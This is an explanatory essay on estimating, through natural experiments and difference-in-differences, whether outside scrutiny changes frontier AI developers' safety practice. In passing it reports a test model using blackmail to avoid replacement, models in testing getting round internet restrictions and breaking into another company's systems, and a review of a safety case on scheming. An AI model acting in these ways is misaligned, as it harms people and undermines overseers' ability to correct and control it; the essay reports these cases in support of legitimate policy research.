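# Does outside scrutiny change how AI developers behave? Estimating the effect from natural experiments

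## What the question asks and why a simple comparison misleads

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) counts twelve that have published a safety framework, a document stating which risks the developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. Journalists, outside evaluators and regulators all watch these companies. Scrutiny here means attention from outsiders who can find out and report what a company does. Safety practice means what a developer does, as distinct from what it says it does, to find and reduce the risks of its models, such as how long it tests them and whether it delays a release when a test goes badly.

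Many people who work on AI policy expect scrutiny to improve safety practice. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that rigorous outside audits would make AI systems safer for their users and for other people they affect. This causal claim is plausible, but a company under pressure could also disclose less, or polish its documents without changing its testing. Checking the claim requires comparing developers under more scrutiny with developers under less, and most of the difficulty is in making that comparison fair.

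### Who watches, and what they can do

Journalists can interview staff, publish leaked documents and embarrass a company publicly, but they cannot make it answer questions or open its files. In 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's contracts barred departing employees from disparaging the company. OpenAI then removed the clauses, and *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) cites this as an example of media influence on a company's inner workings. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only company assessed that had published its full whistleblowing policy, and it did so only after those media reports.

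Outside evaluators are organisations independent of the developer that test its models or review its risk assessments. They can test any public product but need the developer's permission for deeper access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. Brundage and colleagues note that when an assessment draws on non-public information, the developer can substantially influence its timing, scope and publication. In March 2026 the evaluation group METR carried out what *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems, in which evaluators get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. Even so, *Key Institutional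 Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) concludes that independent evaluation still relies on the goodwill of a small group of companies. Developers also do most of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the safety reports that developers publish with their models, and classes 68% as internal.

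Regulators can require companies to report what they do and penalise those that don't. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, list the main duties under California and EU law, which cover incident reporting, model evaluation, risk management and whistleblower protection. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must send the EU's AI Office each update of their safety framework, as Zhu explains, while California gives large developers thirty days to publish a materially changed framework with a justification. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) compares the EU AI Act's fines for breaching its transparency provisions, which are up to €15 million or 3% of annual worldwide turnover, with the $2,500 per violation under a California law on disclosing training data. It considers current enforcement of disclosure rules weak.

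### Why closely watched developers differ from the rest

Comparing the average safety scores of closely watched and little-watched AI developers would give a misleading estimate of the effect of scrutiny, because the two groups also differ in ways that scrutiny did not cause.

Outside scrutiny often follows an accident. During internal testing, OpenAI models got round restrictions on their internet access and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how evaluators then investigated the internal agents involved. A developer that has just had an accident probably had weaker practices to begin with, so a comparison of developers at a single point in time will show low scores for those under heavy scrutiny, even if the scrutiny is helping.

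Large, well-known developers also attract more scrutiny. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to developers that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations or begun such a training run, and it places stricter duties on those with large revenues. Private groups make similar choices. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen companies on how much they disclose. Seven had agreed to submit reports, and the team picked the other six for their significance to the industry. It's unclear which way this biases the comparison, because a large company can afford more safety staff but may also have more products to rush out.

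Openness also attracts scrutiny, and it tends to skew the comparison in the opposite direction from trouble. In May 2025 Anthropic released a 120-page safety report with its model Claude Opus 4, and headlines focused on a test in which the model, placed in a fictional company, used blackmail to avoid being replaced. In *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know*, Goldman (2025) feared that the backlash would make other developers less forthcoming. OpenAI, which had recently released GPT-4.1 without a system card, and Google, which had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model came out, had given journalists less to write about.

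The same holds for safety frameworks. Zhu records that Anthropic has published a marked-up text for every revision of its framework from version 2.2 onward, whereas xAI has published no account of any of its four labelled revisions. A reporter can spot a weakened promise at Anthropic by reading the mark-up, but has to compare two documents line by line to find one at xAI. If companies that disclose a lot also tend to test carefully, the closely watched group will look good for reasons other than scrutiny.

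Scrutiny can also change how much outsiders can see of a company. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that one of its models could not scheme against its developers, and found important gaps. It acknowledged a risk that publishing such criticism would discourage developers from sharing these documents in future. If that happened, a researcher might later find few known problems at developers under little scrutiny partly because those developers had shared less.

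### The score that nobody sees

An invented example shows how far wrong the simple comparison can go. On a scale of safety practice from 0 to 100, closely watched developers average 55 and the others average 60. Scrutiny seems to cost five points. But suppose the first group drew its attention through accidents, and would have averaged only 45 had nobody been watching. Scrutiny then raised its practice by ten points, and the comparison has got even the sign wrong. The observed gap is the sum of two parts:

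observed gap = effect of scrutiny + gap that would have existed anyway

−5 = (55 − 45) + (45 − 60) = 10 − 15

Statisticians call the second part selection bias. It can just as easily make scrutiny look more effective than it is. If journalists had instead focused on careful, open developers who score 70 with scrutiny and would have scored 68 without it, those developers would be ten points ahead of the others, but scrutiny would have caused only two of those points.

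The effect of scrutiny on a developer is therefore the difference between what the developer does under more scrutiny and what it would do over the same period under less. Only one of these happens, so a researcher has to infer the other, called the counterfactual (the 45 in the example), usually from other developers or from an earlier period.

Published comparisons of AI companies have this problem. Wan and colleagues found that signatories of the EU Code of Practice scored 11.2 points higher on their transparency index than non-signatories, yet they judged that the policy had so far had minimal impact. The timing supports that judgment, because the team and the companies prepared most of the reports in May and June 2025, before the EU published the final Code in July. Companies had seen drafts and could have prepared for the Code, but a simpler explanation is that more open companies were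 more willing to sign. The comparison also covers only thirteen companies, so one outlier can shift a group's average a lot. IBM scored 95, while the overall mean was about 41.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scores companies on promises they made to the US government from 2023 onward. It finds a similar pattern, with early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scoring higher. This correlation would appear whether the promises changed the companies or the more diligent companies signed first.

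### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

The best remedy would be to assign reporters and evaluators to some developers at random. Researchers can rarely do that, so they look for a natural experiment, an event outside their control that changes the supposed cause for some units for reasons unrelated to the outcome. One kind is a coverage shock, a sudden rise or fall in scrutiny that the watched company's own conduct did not cause, such as when a newspaper closes its technology desk or an evaluator loses a grant. In finance, analysts tend to follow better firms, so *Do Analysts Matter for Governance?* (Chen, Harford and Lin, 2014) studies firms that lost an analyst because a brokerage had closed or merged.

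Most studies of this kind then use a calculation called difference-in-differences. In the example of the invented developers, a news agency might hire a team of reporters to cover only the developers near its existing office. Those are the treated developers, and the rest are the comparison developers. The researcher scores both groups before the reporters start work and again a year later.

| Invented practice scores | Before | After | Change |
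|---|---|---|---|
| Treated developers | 42 | 55 | +13 |
| Comparison developers | 57 | 60 | +3 |

effect = (treated after − treated before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

effect = (55 − 42) − (60 − 57) = 13 − 3 = 10

The comparison developers improved by three points without the reporters, perhaps because testing tools got better for everyone. We assume that the treated developers would also have gained three points without the reporters, from 42 to 45, and attribute the rest of their gain to scrutiny.

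This assumption is called parallel trends. The two groups don't need to start at the same level. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) points out that the method allows for selection bias as long as the bias is the same in both periods, and here the underlying gap stays at fifteen points throughout. The estimate would be wrong if the treated group would have changed by a different amount anyway. For example, if these developers had recently had accidents and were already repairing their procedures, they might have gained eight points without any reporters. The true effect would then be five points, but the formula would still give ten.

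No test can settle whether parallel trends holds. *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains that this is because nobody observes how the treated group would have fared after the event without treatment. Researchers instead check whether the two groups moved together for several years beforehand. If they did, it is more believable that they would have continued to. This is useful evidence, but it would not reveal the effect of a scandal in the same month as the coverage shock.

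The method also assumes that nobody reacts in advance. Suppose the treated developers heard that reporters were coming and tightened their procedures early, lifting their "before" score from 38 to 42. The full effect would be fourteen points, and the calculation would miss four of them.

### Instrumental variables and exclusion

Sometimes an event changes a developer's chance of being scrutinized without determining whether it is. Suppose an evaluator has enough staff to assess half of the developers and draws lots to decide which to invite. Some invited developers refuse, and some uninvited ones arrange an assessment elsewhere. Comparing assessed developers with unassessed ones would reintroduce selection bias, because a company confident in its practices is more likely to accept.

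The researcher can instead compare invited with uninvited developers, because they differ only by chance. Suppose that 70% of invited developers and 30% of the others end up with an assessment, and that the invited group later scores four points higher on average. The invitation raised the chance of an assessment by 40 percentage points. If assessments account for the whole gain, they raised scores by an average of 4 ÷ 0.4 = 10 points among developers that were assessed only because they were invited. The invitation is an instrumental variable, meaning that it changes scrutiny and has no other connection with safety practice.

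The "no other connection" part is the exclusion assumption, and it often fails without anyone noticing. If each invitation came with a free testing manual, some of the four points might be due to the manual. The division would then magnify the error, so each point due to the manual would add two and a half points to the estimate. Natural experiments of every kind need this assumption. Chen and colleagues state it for their study: a brokerage's closure should affect how managers treat shareholders only by changing the number of analysts who follow the firm. A new AI law that introduced inspections and also required developers to run extra safety tests would violate the assumption, because the tests could improve practice even if no inspector ever visited.

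### What researchers have estimated so far

A search of preprints, news and the web up to early December 2026 found no published study that estimates the causal effect of scrutiny on frontier AI developers' safety practices. The search was not exhaustive, so one may exist. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* uses game theory to model how media coverage could alter developers' incentives, but it does not measure the effect in real companies.

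*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) has already applied difference-in-differences to another subject in the AI industry, Project Glasswing, which gave software vendors a frontier model for finding flaws in their own code. Outside security researchers shifted their efforts from those vendors' code to the code of vendors without the model. That study tracked 7,237 researchers, whereas a study of scrutiny would have only about a dozen developers.

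The closest study to this question is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026. They collected 1,120 findings about frontier models from 449 evaluation reports and identified 179 that met their criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these, or 86%, they found no specific and proportionate public response from the company, by which they meant a documented fix that the company explicitly attributed to the finding. This gives good reason to doubt that developers routinely respond to outside findings in public, but it is much weaker evidence about the effect of scrutiny. Companies might have made some of the 25 remaining fixes without any outside report, and they may have fixed some of the other 154 problems without crediting the evaluator. A count of responses also leaves out cases where a developer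 tested more carefully beforehand because it expected evaluators to look.

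## Deciding which effect to estimate

"Does scrutiny work?" combines several questions, and evidence on one may be of little help in answering another. For example, reporters might reliably get developers to fix published faults but not to test more carefully. A researcher can rarely answer more than one or two of these questions by studying a single event, so they have to choose an effect before looking for a natural experiment.

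### Correction and deterrence

Correction means fixing a fault after outsiders expose it, while deterrence means avoiding faults in advance because the developer expects someone to look. Most familiar stories about the press and technology companies are about correction. In May 2024 Google added AI-written answers to its search results, and one of them recommended putting glue on pizza. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* credits the media backlash with making Google improve the feature. But Google might have fixed it anyway, and we can't tell from this episode whether the company tested its next feature any better.

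A count of corrections, like the Belfer Center's, leaves out deterrence, which can be the larger part of the effect. Suppose a developer would commit 20 faults a year without scrutiny but commits 12 with it. Reporters expose four of the 12, and the developer fixes one. Although the developer corrected only one in four of the exposed faults, scrutiny reduced the total remaining from 20 to 11, and deterrence accounts for eight of those nine.

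A study of correction tracks individual faults, and it needs reporters to have covered some and not others for a reason unrelated to how serious the faults were. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, found such a reason in an investment fund's lobbying. Between 1999 and 2002 the fund lobbied the British and American press to cover corporate governance violations in Russia, and coverage made companies more likely to reverse them. The study used the fund's shareholdings at the start of the period as an instrument for coverage. The exclusion assumption is open to doubt because a shareholder can also pressure managers directly.

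A study of deterrence tracks developers' conduct over time, including conduct that no outsider has yet reported. Brazil's government audited the use of federal money in randomly chosen municipalities. *Estimating the Impacts of Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that a past audit reduced later corruption by 8%. An evaluator could similarly choose AI developers for assessment by lottery, then compare how the developers that were and weren't chosen test their next models. Even a lottery misses part of the deterrence, because municipalities that weren't audited also knew they might be drawn next time.

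### Whose practice, which watcher and how long

If the comparison developers also tightened their testing after reading about a rival's embarrassment, difference-in-differences subtracts that improvement and understates the effect on the whole industry. Such spillovers can also bias the estimate for the watched developer. To estimate an industry-wide effect, a researcher needs to compare groups of companies that don't react to each other, such as those in separate national markets. Frontier developers compete globally and read the same news, so there may be little to compare them with except the industry's own past.

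Increases and decreases in outside scrutiny may not have equal and opposite effects. A developer that hired a testing team under pressure from reporters may keep the team after the reporters leave. Researchers can therefore use newsroom closures and lost grants to estimate the effect of less scrutiny, and new reporting desks and new inspection powers to estimate the effect of more. Pooling the two kinds of event requires assuming that their effects are equal and opposite.

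The effect of scrutiny also depends on how many watchers there already are. *The Effect of Newspaper Entry and Exit on Electoral Politics* (2011) found that a US market's first newspaper raised voter turnout far more than a second or third did. *Meet the Press* (Drago, Nannicini and Sobbrio, 2014) studied Italian cities from 1993 to 2010 and found that newspapers after the first also had effects, including on the efficiency of city government. It's unclear which pattern AI developers would follow. Many reporters already follow OpenAI, so a researcher using a shock to its coverage can only estimate the effect of adding or losing one watcher. To estimate the effect of first exposure, the researcher would need a developer that had previously attracted almost no attention.

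Finally, researchers must choose how long to allow for a response. A developer can delete a contract clause within days, but better testing may take a year or more. *Hospital Performance Reports* (Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler, 2005) followed Wisconsin hospitals after a group of employers published ratings of some of them. Nine months later, the publicly rated hospitals were doing more to improve quality than the others, but the study used two years of patient data to judge whether care had improved. A short window is enough for changes to policies and documents, and it leaves less time for unrelated events to interfere. Changes in testing call for a longer window, provided that the change in scrutiny lasts and the comparison developers remain comparable.

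### How scrutiny reaches a developer

Scrutiny works because someone acts on what it reveals, or because the developer fears that someone will. The appropriate policy depends on what developers respond to. If they mostly respond to new information, confidential reports would be enough, but pressure from customers requires the findings to be public.

| Channel | Why a developer would respond | Sign that sets the channel apart |
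|---|---|---|
| Customers | Buyers may leave | Larger response for products whose buyers can easily switch |
| Investors | Money may become harder to raise | Larger response shortly before a funding round or share sale |
| Staff and recruits | Researchers may resign or refuse offers | Response to faults that anger staff but don't affect customers, such as harsh exit contracts |
| Courts and legislators | Lawsuits, fines or new laws may follow | Larger response where the conduct is illegal and authorities enforce the law |
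| Learning | The developer didn't know about the fault | Equal response to a private report and a public one, and none to a fault it already knew about |

These signs mostly concern which developers respond, and to what. Actual losses of customers or staff are less useful evidence, because a developer that fixes a fault quickly may never suffer them.

The Wisconsin study is a rare attempt to separate learning from outside pressure. The public report covered 24 hospitals in the employers' area. The researchers randomly assigned the state's other 98 general hospitals to get either a private report on their own performance or no report. Eight hospitals in the public report began with worse-than-expected obstetrics scores, and only one still scored worse than expected two years later. Among the other hospitals that began with worse-than-expected scores, two-thirds of those that got a private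 report still had them after two years, as did almost as large a share of those that got no report.

A comparison of average improvement across all the hospitals was less clear. Hospitals with public reports and those with private reports both improved more than hospitals with no report, by similar amounts. Public reports did better than private ones only when the researchers left out one large hospital whose rating had fallen. I would be wary of a conclusion that depends on removing one hospital out of about a hundred, especially a hospital that got worse.

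The evidence for learning is stronger because the hospitals that got a private report were chosen at random, whereas inclusion in the public report depended on location.

Customers don't seem to have driven the response. Market shares didn't change, even though people who had seen the report were better at naming the low-rated hospitals two years later. Most local doctors worked with a single hospital, so patients who wanted to switch hospitals would usually have had to switch doctors too. Many AI customers can switch more easily, so pressure from customers could have a stronger effect on AI developers.

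In Brazil, the threat of legal action seems to have reduced corruption more than the threat of losing votes. A past audit raised the chance of later legal action by 20%, and Avis and colleagues attribute most of the fall in corruption to politicians' fear of consequences other than losing votes. J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, describes these consequences as mainly legal. Avis and colleagues' attribution depends on a mathematical model of how politicians decide, so it is less certain than the 8% fall itself.

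### Two models of media and AI safety

Two related teams have used evolutionary game theory to work out when media coverage would make AI development safer. In these models, players copy strategies that earn more than average, and researchers calculate which strategies spread.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* models developers and users as evolving populations and media outlets as fixed. Developers choose between safe products, which cost more to make, and unsafe ones, and earn money whenever a user adopts their product. Users gain from adopting a safe product and lose from adopting an unsafe one. They can always adopt, never adopt, pay to follow a reliable outlet, or follow a free outlet whose advice is no better than chance.

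Only followers of the reliable outlet treat safe and unsafe developers differently. The payoffs therefore imply that safe development is the more profitable choice when

(2q − 1) × b × s > c

where q is the probability that the reliable outlet is right, b is what a developer earns from an adoption, s is the share of users who follow that outlet, and c is the extra cost of safety. With the values q = 0.9, b = 0.4 and c = 0.1, at least 31% of users must follow it. If q falls to 0.5, the left side is zero and no amount of coverage helps.

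The price of access affects developers by changing s. In the simulations, safe development broke down once following the reliable outlet cost more than about 0.35, or safety cost more than about 0.25. When nearly every product is safe, users who adopt products without advice do better than those who pay for it, so s falls and unsafe developers return. Reliable advice then becomes valuable again, and the cycle restarts. The populations instead collapsed from 38.6% of more than a million starting mixes of strategies to a state in which every developer was unsafe and no user adopted anything. Simulations of smaller populations, in which players occasionally tried a strategy at random, could escape from that state.

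Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, add regulators and let commentators, meaning the media and other opinion leaders, choose how hard to work. A commentator can pay to investigate or can guess. Correct advice improves its reputation and wrong advice damages it. If every user follows the advice, investigating pays when its cost is below

chance that a guess is wrong × (reward for being right + penalty for being wrong)

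With a 50% chance of error and a reward and penalty of 1 each, commentators investigate only if it costs them less than 1. If it costs more, or if they have little reputation at stake, they stop investigating and unsafe development rises.

A developer's earnings in one set of the model's values show what is at stake:

| Situation, when users follow the advice | Safe developer earns | Unsafe developer earns |
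|---|---|---|
| Commentator investigates the developer | 3.5 | 0 |
| Commentator guesses, regulator is effective | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Commentator guesses, regulator is ineffective | 1.5 | 2 |

When commentators in the model investigate developers, developers benefit from acting safely even without a regulator, and regulators then tend to stop making an effort. If commentators investigate regulators instead, users learn only whether the regulator is doing its job, and developers still need the threat of a fine to act safely.

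*Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models users who deal with developers repeatedly and can check them directly. A state in which all developers are safe and all users adopt their products is stable only if the penalty for unsafe products exceeds the cost of safety. Checking also needs to be easy, because developers start to exploit users who have stopped doing it.

### From predictions to hypotheses

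These models are not evidence about real companies, because the researchers chose the payoffs. Balabanova and colleagues turned to theory partly because there was no clear data on the effects of different regulatory mechanisms. The models also leave out investors and staff. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* the harm from an unsafe product falls on its user, who therefore has a reason to avoid it. But if an AI system helps a criminal attack a hospital's computers, the victims may never have been the developer's customers, so a boycott is less likely.

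Researchers can still use the models to find hypotheses to test. The inequality above implies that accuracy matters more than the volume of coverage. If so, losing investigative articles should worsen safety practice, while losing the same number of articles that only repeat company announcements should not. A researcher could test this by comparing closures of outlets that publish mainly one kind or the other. Equal effects would count against the hypothesis.

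The table of earnings also suggests a test: a loss of reporters should do more damage at developers that no effective regulator supervises. When the investigation is lost, unsafe development earns more without an effective regulator (2 against 1.5), but safe development still earns slightly more with one (1.5 against 1.25). The opposite result is also plausible, since regulators may rely on news stories to decide whom to investigate. Reporting would then matter most where a regulator could act on it.

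### Writing the question down

A well-posed question fixes all of these choices in one sentence: by how much does *this change in scrutiny* alter *this practice* at *these developers* within *this period*, compared with *this alternative*? Here it is for each kind of scrutiny:

- Journalists: by how much does the closure of a newspaper's technology desk alter the number of days that developers already covered by several other outlets spend testing a model before release, within one year, compared with the desk staying open?
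- Outside evaluators: by how much does a first assessment, offered by lot, alter the share of known serious faults that a developer fixes before releasing its next model, within 18 months, compared with no assessment?
- Regulators: by how much does the start of unannounced inspections alter how often large developers delay a release after a failed safety test, within two years, compared with the same safety rules and no inspections?

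## Measuring safety practice when scrutiny also changes what is recorded

If a researcher measures safety practice by counting the faults that outsiders find in a developer's models, scrutiny affects the count in two ways. The developer may leave fewer faults in its models, which lowers the count, and outsiders find more of the faults that remain, which raises it. The second change is called a detection effect, and it can make an improvement in safety practice look like a decline.

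### Fewer faults, more records

Suppose a developer's models have 100 serious faults in a year, and outsiders find 30% of them. A news agency then assigns a team of reporters to the company. The developer tests more carefully and cuts the number of faults to 80, but the reporters raise the share that outsiders find to 50%.

| Invented figures | Actual faults | Share found | Recorded faults |
|---|---|---|---|
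| Before the new reporters | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| After | 80 | 50% | 40 |

Recorded faults rose by a third even though actual faults fell by a fifth. The count would have risen above the original 30 as long as outsiders found more than 37.5% of the 80 remaining faults.

Difference-in-differences doesn't solve this problem, because the extra reporters affect detection only at the treated developer. If the comparison developers stay at 30 recorded faults, the calculation gives an effect of +10, and scrutiny appears to have done harm.

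When scrutiny falls, recorded faults can also fall even as actual faults rise. If a newspaper closes its technology desk, a developer's faults might rise from 100 to 120 while the share found drops from 30% to 20%. Recorded faults would then fall from 30 to 24, as if the developer behaved better under less scrutiny.

We can't tell from the number of recorded faults alone how many faults occurred. Buechel and Muehlheusser point out in *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* that different intensities of monitoring can produce identical records even when the underlying misconduct differs greatly. For example, 30 recorded faults could mean 100 faults of which outsiders found 30%, or 60 of which they found half.

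When a measure counts good practices instead of faults, the detection effect makes scrutiny look more effective than it is. The Foundation Model Transparency Index asked companies for reports in 2024, and several said they did not use human labour to create training data. The index could then give credit for more, although the companies had only described what they were already doing.

### Estimating the faults that nobody found

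Regulators' databases have the same gap. Konisky and Reenock, in *Compliance Bias and Environmental (In)Justice*, studied violations of the US Clean Air Act, where a polluting plant that no officer catches can enter the database as compliant. They used a method that Feinstein (1990), in *Detection Controlled Estimation*, developed for such records. It estimates two equations together, one for whether a violation occurs and one for whether an inspector detects it:

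chance of a recorded violation = chance of a violation × chance of detecting it

A clean record can mean either that nothing was wrong or that nobody noticed. Researchers can separate the two by using something that affects detection but not conduct, such as which inspector happened to visit. If inspector A records violations at 20% of plants and inspector B at 10% of very similar plants, B is probably missing at least half of the plants with violations. Estimating the share that even the best inspector misses requires further assumptions in the statistical model.

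Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, applied the idea to US tax audits from 1982 and 1985. The average examiner detected about half of the evasion, so estimating total evasion in 1985 meant multiplying the detected amount by about 1.96. The amount detected depended at least as much on differences between examiners as on differences between taxpayers. Feinstein advised caution about the absolute detection rates, and assumed that examiners never reported evasion that hadn't happened. That assumption would be hard to defend for news stories about AI.

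Two reports may also describe the same lapse, because AI models can inherit faults from their predecessors. Feinstein (1989) faced a similar problem in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, a study of more than a thousand reactor inspections, and had to allow for violations that persisted from one inspection to the next.

A company under scrutiny may also adapt to its inspector. Jin and Lee's *A Tale of Repetition* found that inspectors new to a Florida restaurant tended to report 27% more violations than inspectors who had been there before. New inspectors paid closer attention, but restaurants also concentrated on whatever their usual inspector cared about. An AI developer could learn which tests an evaluator always runs. The choice of evaluator would then affect both how the developer behaves and which problems are detected, and the method would no longer separate the two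 effects.

A dozen developers is too few to estimate equations like these reliably. A less demanding approach is to have two teams test the same model independently. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, the other finds 15, and 6 appear on both lists. The second team then caught 30% of the faults the first team found. If it caught the same share of all faults, the total is about 50 (15 ÷ 0.3). Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way. The estimate will be too low if both teams mostly find the obvious faults.

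### What Arthur Andersen's collapse revealed

The most useful precedent comes from accounting. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how much fraud normally goes undetected at large US companies. Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of those companies in 2001, when a fraud scandal at its client Enron destroyed its reputation. Its other clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reason to examine their accounts closely, while journalists and short-sellers looked for similar frauds.

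The study counted only alleged frauds that had started before 30 November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. No company could go back and avoid a fraud it had already begun, so the extra scrutiny could change how many frauds people found but not how many there were. This gives a simple formula:

normal detection rate = share of other companies caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

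The published figures imply that auditors exposed fraud at 14 of the 2,404 other companies (0.58%) and 7 of the 353 former Andersen clients (1.98%), a ratio of about 0.29. Other kinds of misconduct gave ratios between 0.34 and 0.52. The best estimate combines auditor-exposed fraud with corrections to company accounts and implies that people normally detect one fraud in three (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%).

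The formula is valid only if fraud was equally common in both groups beforehand. Dyck and colleagues compared the groups on eight measures for 1998 to 2000 and found no sign that Andersen's clients were worse. The formula also assumes that the new scrutiny exposed every fraud at those clients. If some stayed hidden, the normal detection rate is lower than one in three. The researchers also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, after the panic had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups. This makes it less likely that former Andersen clients were more prone to fraud or to getting caught.

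A study of AI developers could use the same restriction to past conduct. In the example at the start of this section, the new reporters might also examine the previous year's models, raising the total found there from 30 to 50. Under the same level of scrutiny, the old models would then have 50 recorded faults and the new ones 40. Since 40 ÷ 50 = 0.8, the researcher would correctly conclude that faults fell by a fifth, without needing to know that the reporters find exactly half of them.

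Comparing old models with new ones works only if the old models are still available in their original form and get as much attention as the new ones. Reporters will usually care more about the latest release, so the researcher would be safer running the same tests on both. Newer models can also fail in new ways because they can do more. A comparison group can help account for this, since other developers' models are improving too.

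### Incident databases and company filings

The AI Incident Database, one of the largest public records of harm from AI systems, draws mainly on news stories. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) analysed its 962 incidents and the 4,743 reports behind them. The incidents range from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams, and contributors need only a "plausible argument" that harm occurred. Many entries therefore describe what a user or another company did with an AI system and contain little information about how the developer tested it.

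Incident databases are also extremely exposed to the detection effect. Incidents that no journalist covers usually don't enter them, so a study of newsroom closures that relied on these databases would partly measure the loss of coverage rather than changes in developers' behavior.

Counting how companies respond to incidents has the same problem. Only 48 of the 962 incidents had an official response on record. Even among new incidents since 2023, when the database's editors began tagging responses, the share was 5.8%. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) took 9,705 entries from three databases and classified responses in 6,893 of them. The results are compatible because the paper counted actions by anyone involved, including lawsuits, advice to users and denials. It used one news article per entry, so it would miss any fix made after the article,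 and it did not check whether anyone carried out the actions they announced. More reporters would mean more follow-up stories, and so more recorded fixes, even if companies fixed nothing extra.

Securities filings depend less on the press. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, matched incidents to the risk warnings that US-registered companies must give investors. They had filings from before and after 1,901 incidents:

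| Did the company's filings mention this type of risk? | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 44.5% |
| Only after | 5.2% |
| Only before | 0.4% |
| Neither | 50.0% |

Only 1% of the incidents led to a revision that referred to the incident. The matching is fairly coarse because it sorts all risks into 24 types. When Allmendinger and colleagues counted a warning about any AI harm, the share with no warning fell from 50% to 26%.

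Companies file on a regular schedule and can face legal liability for misleading statements, so a researcher can collect the same documents whether or not reporters are paying attention. But the filings only cover risks that matter to investors. Filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures and for 2% of harms to society at large, such as damage to the information people rely on. A cautious lawyer may also add a warning even though the engineers have not changed how they test. Such warnings have also become more common in general, with the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rising from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

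Requiring companies to report incidents would reduce dependence on journalists but would not end the detection effect. French nuclear plant managers must declare safety incidents to the regulator. *Evaluating the effect of local monitoring on nuclear safety* notes that some incidents still go undetected, and that managers may have reasons not to report others, for instance if declaring them affects their pay. Under closer scrutiny, a manager might run a safer plant and also declare more of what goes wrong.

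### Indexes that change what they measure

Companies averaged 37 points out of 100 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The index's team changed its methods in both 2024 and 2025, so the scores don't reliably show that openness rose and then fell.

In 2023 the team gathered public information itself. In 2024 it asked companies to submit reports, and they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 of the 100 indicators, which accounted for much of the improvement. According to Wan and colleagues, companies also set up internal processes for answering the index. The index thus caused much of the change it recorded. This is a real effect of scrutiny on disclosure, but it would be hard to separate from the effect of another change in scrutiny that happened at the same time.

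In 2025 the team rewrote many indicators and scored a different set of companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Among companies scored in both years, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14 and Amazon two, so new entrants don't explain the whole fall. But because the indicators changed, these totals don't show how much disclosure declined. Individual items are more informative. In 2024 AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not, which is a withdrawal of information however the index is scored.

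The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes closer to measuring safety practice. It grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, one of which covers the tests companies have carried out on their leading models. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic had the highest grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. Seven experts reviewed the evidence and individually decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged their grades.

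The Future of Life Institute's overall grade is a poor outcome measure for a study of scrutiny, partly because the evidence behind it includes news reports. The institute says investigative journalism has revealed practices that companies had not disclosed, and one of the two indicators it added in 2026 covers publicly reported safety incidents and how the company responded. A developer could therefore get a better grade for the same conduct if reporters stopped covering it. The institute also acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and that it has to take official company reports as truthful.

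Whether a company answers the institute's survey also counts toward its grade, as one of the index's 37 indicators. In 2026 xAI did not respond, for the first time since the first edition, and its grade fell from D to F. The fall may be due partly to worse safety practice and partly to the missing answers.

Both indexes are also forms of scrutiny. The Future of Life Institute lists *The New York Times*, Reuters and the *Financial Times* among the outlets that covered its December 2025 edition. A company that expects such coverage has a reason to prepare for it. Wan and colleagues noticed that the five members of the Frontier Model Forum in their sample all ranked in the middle. They suggest that major companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, an index would mostly affect companies near the bottom.

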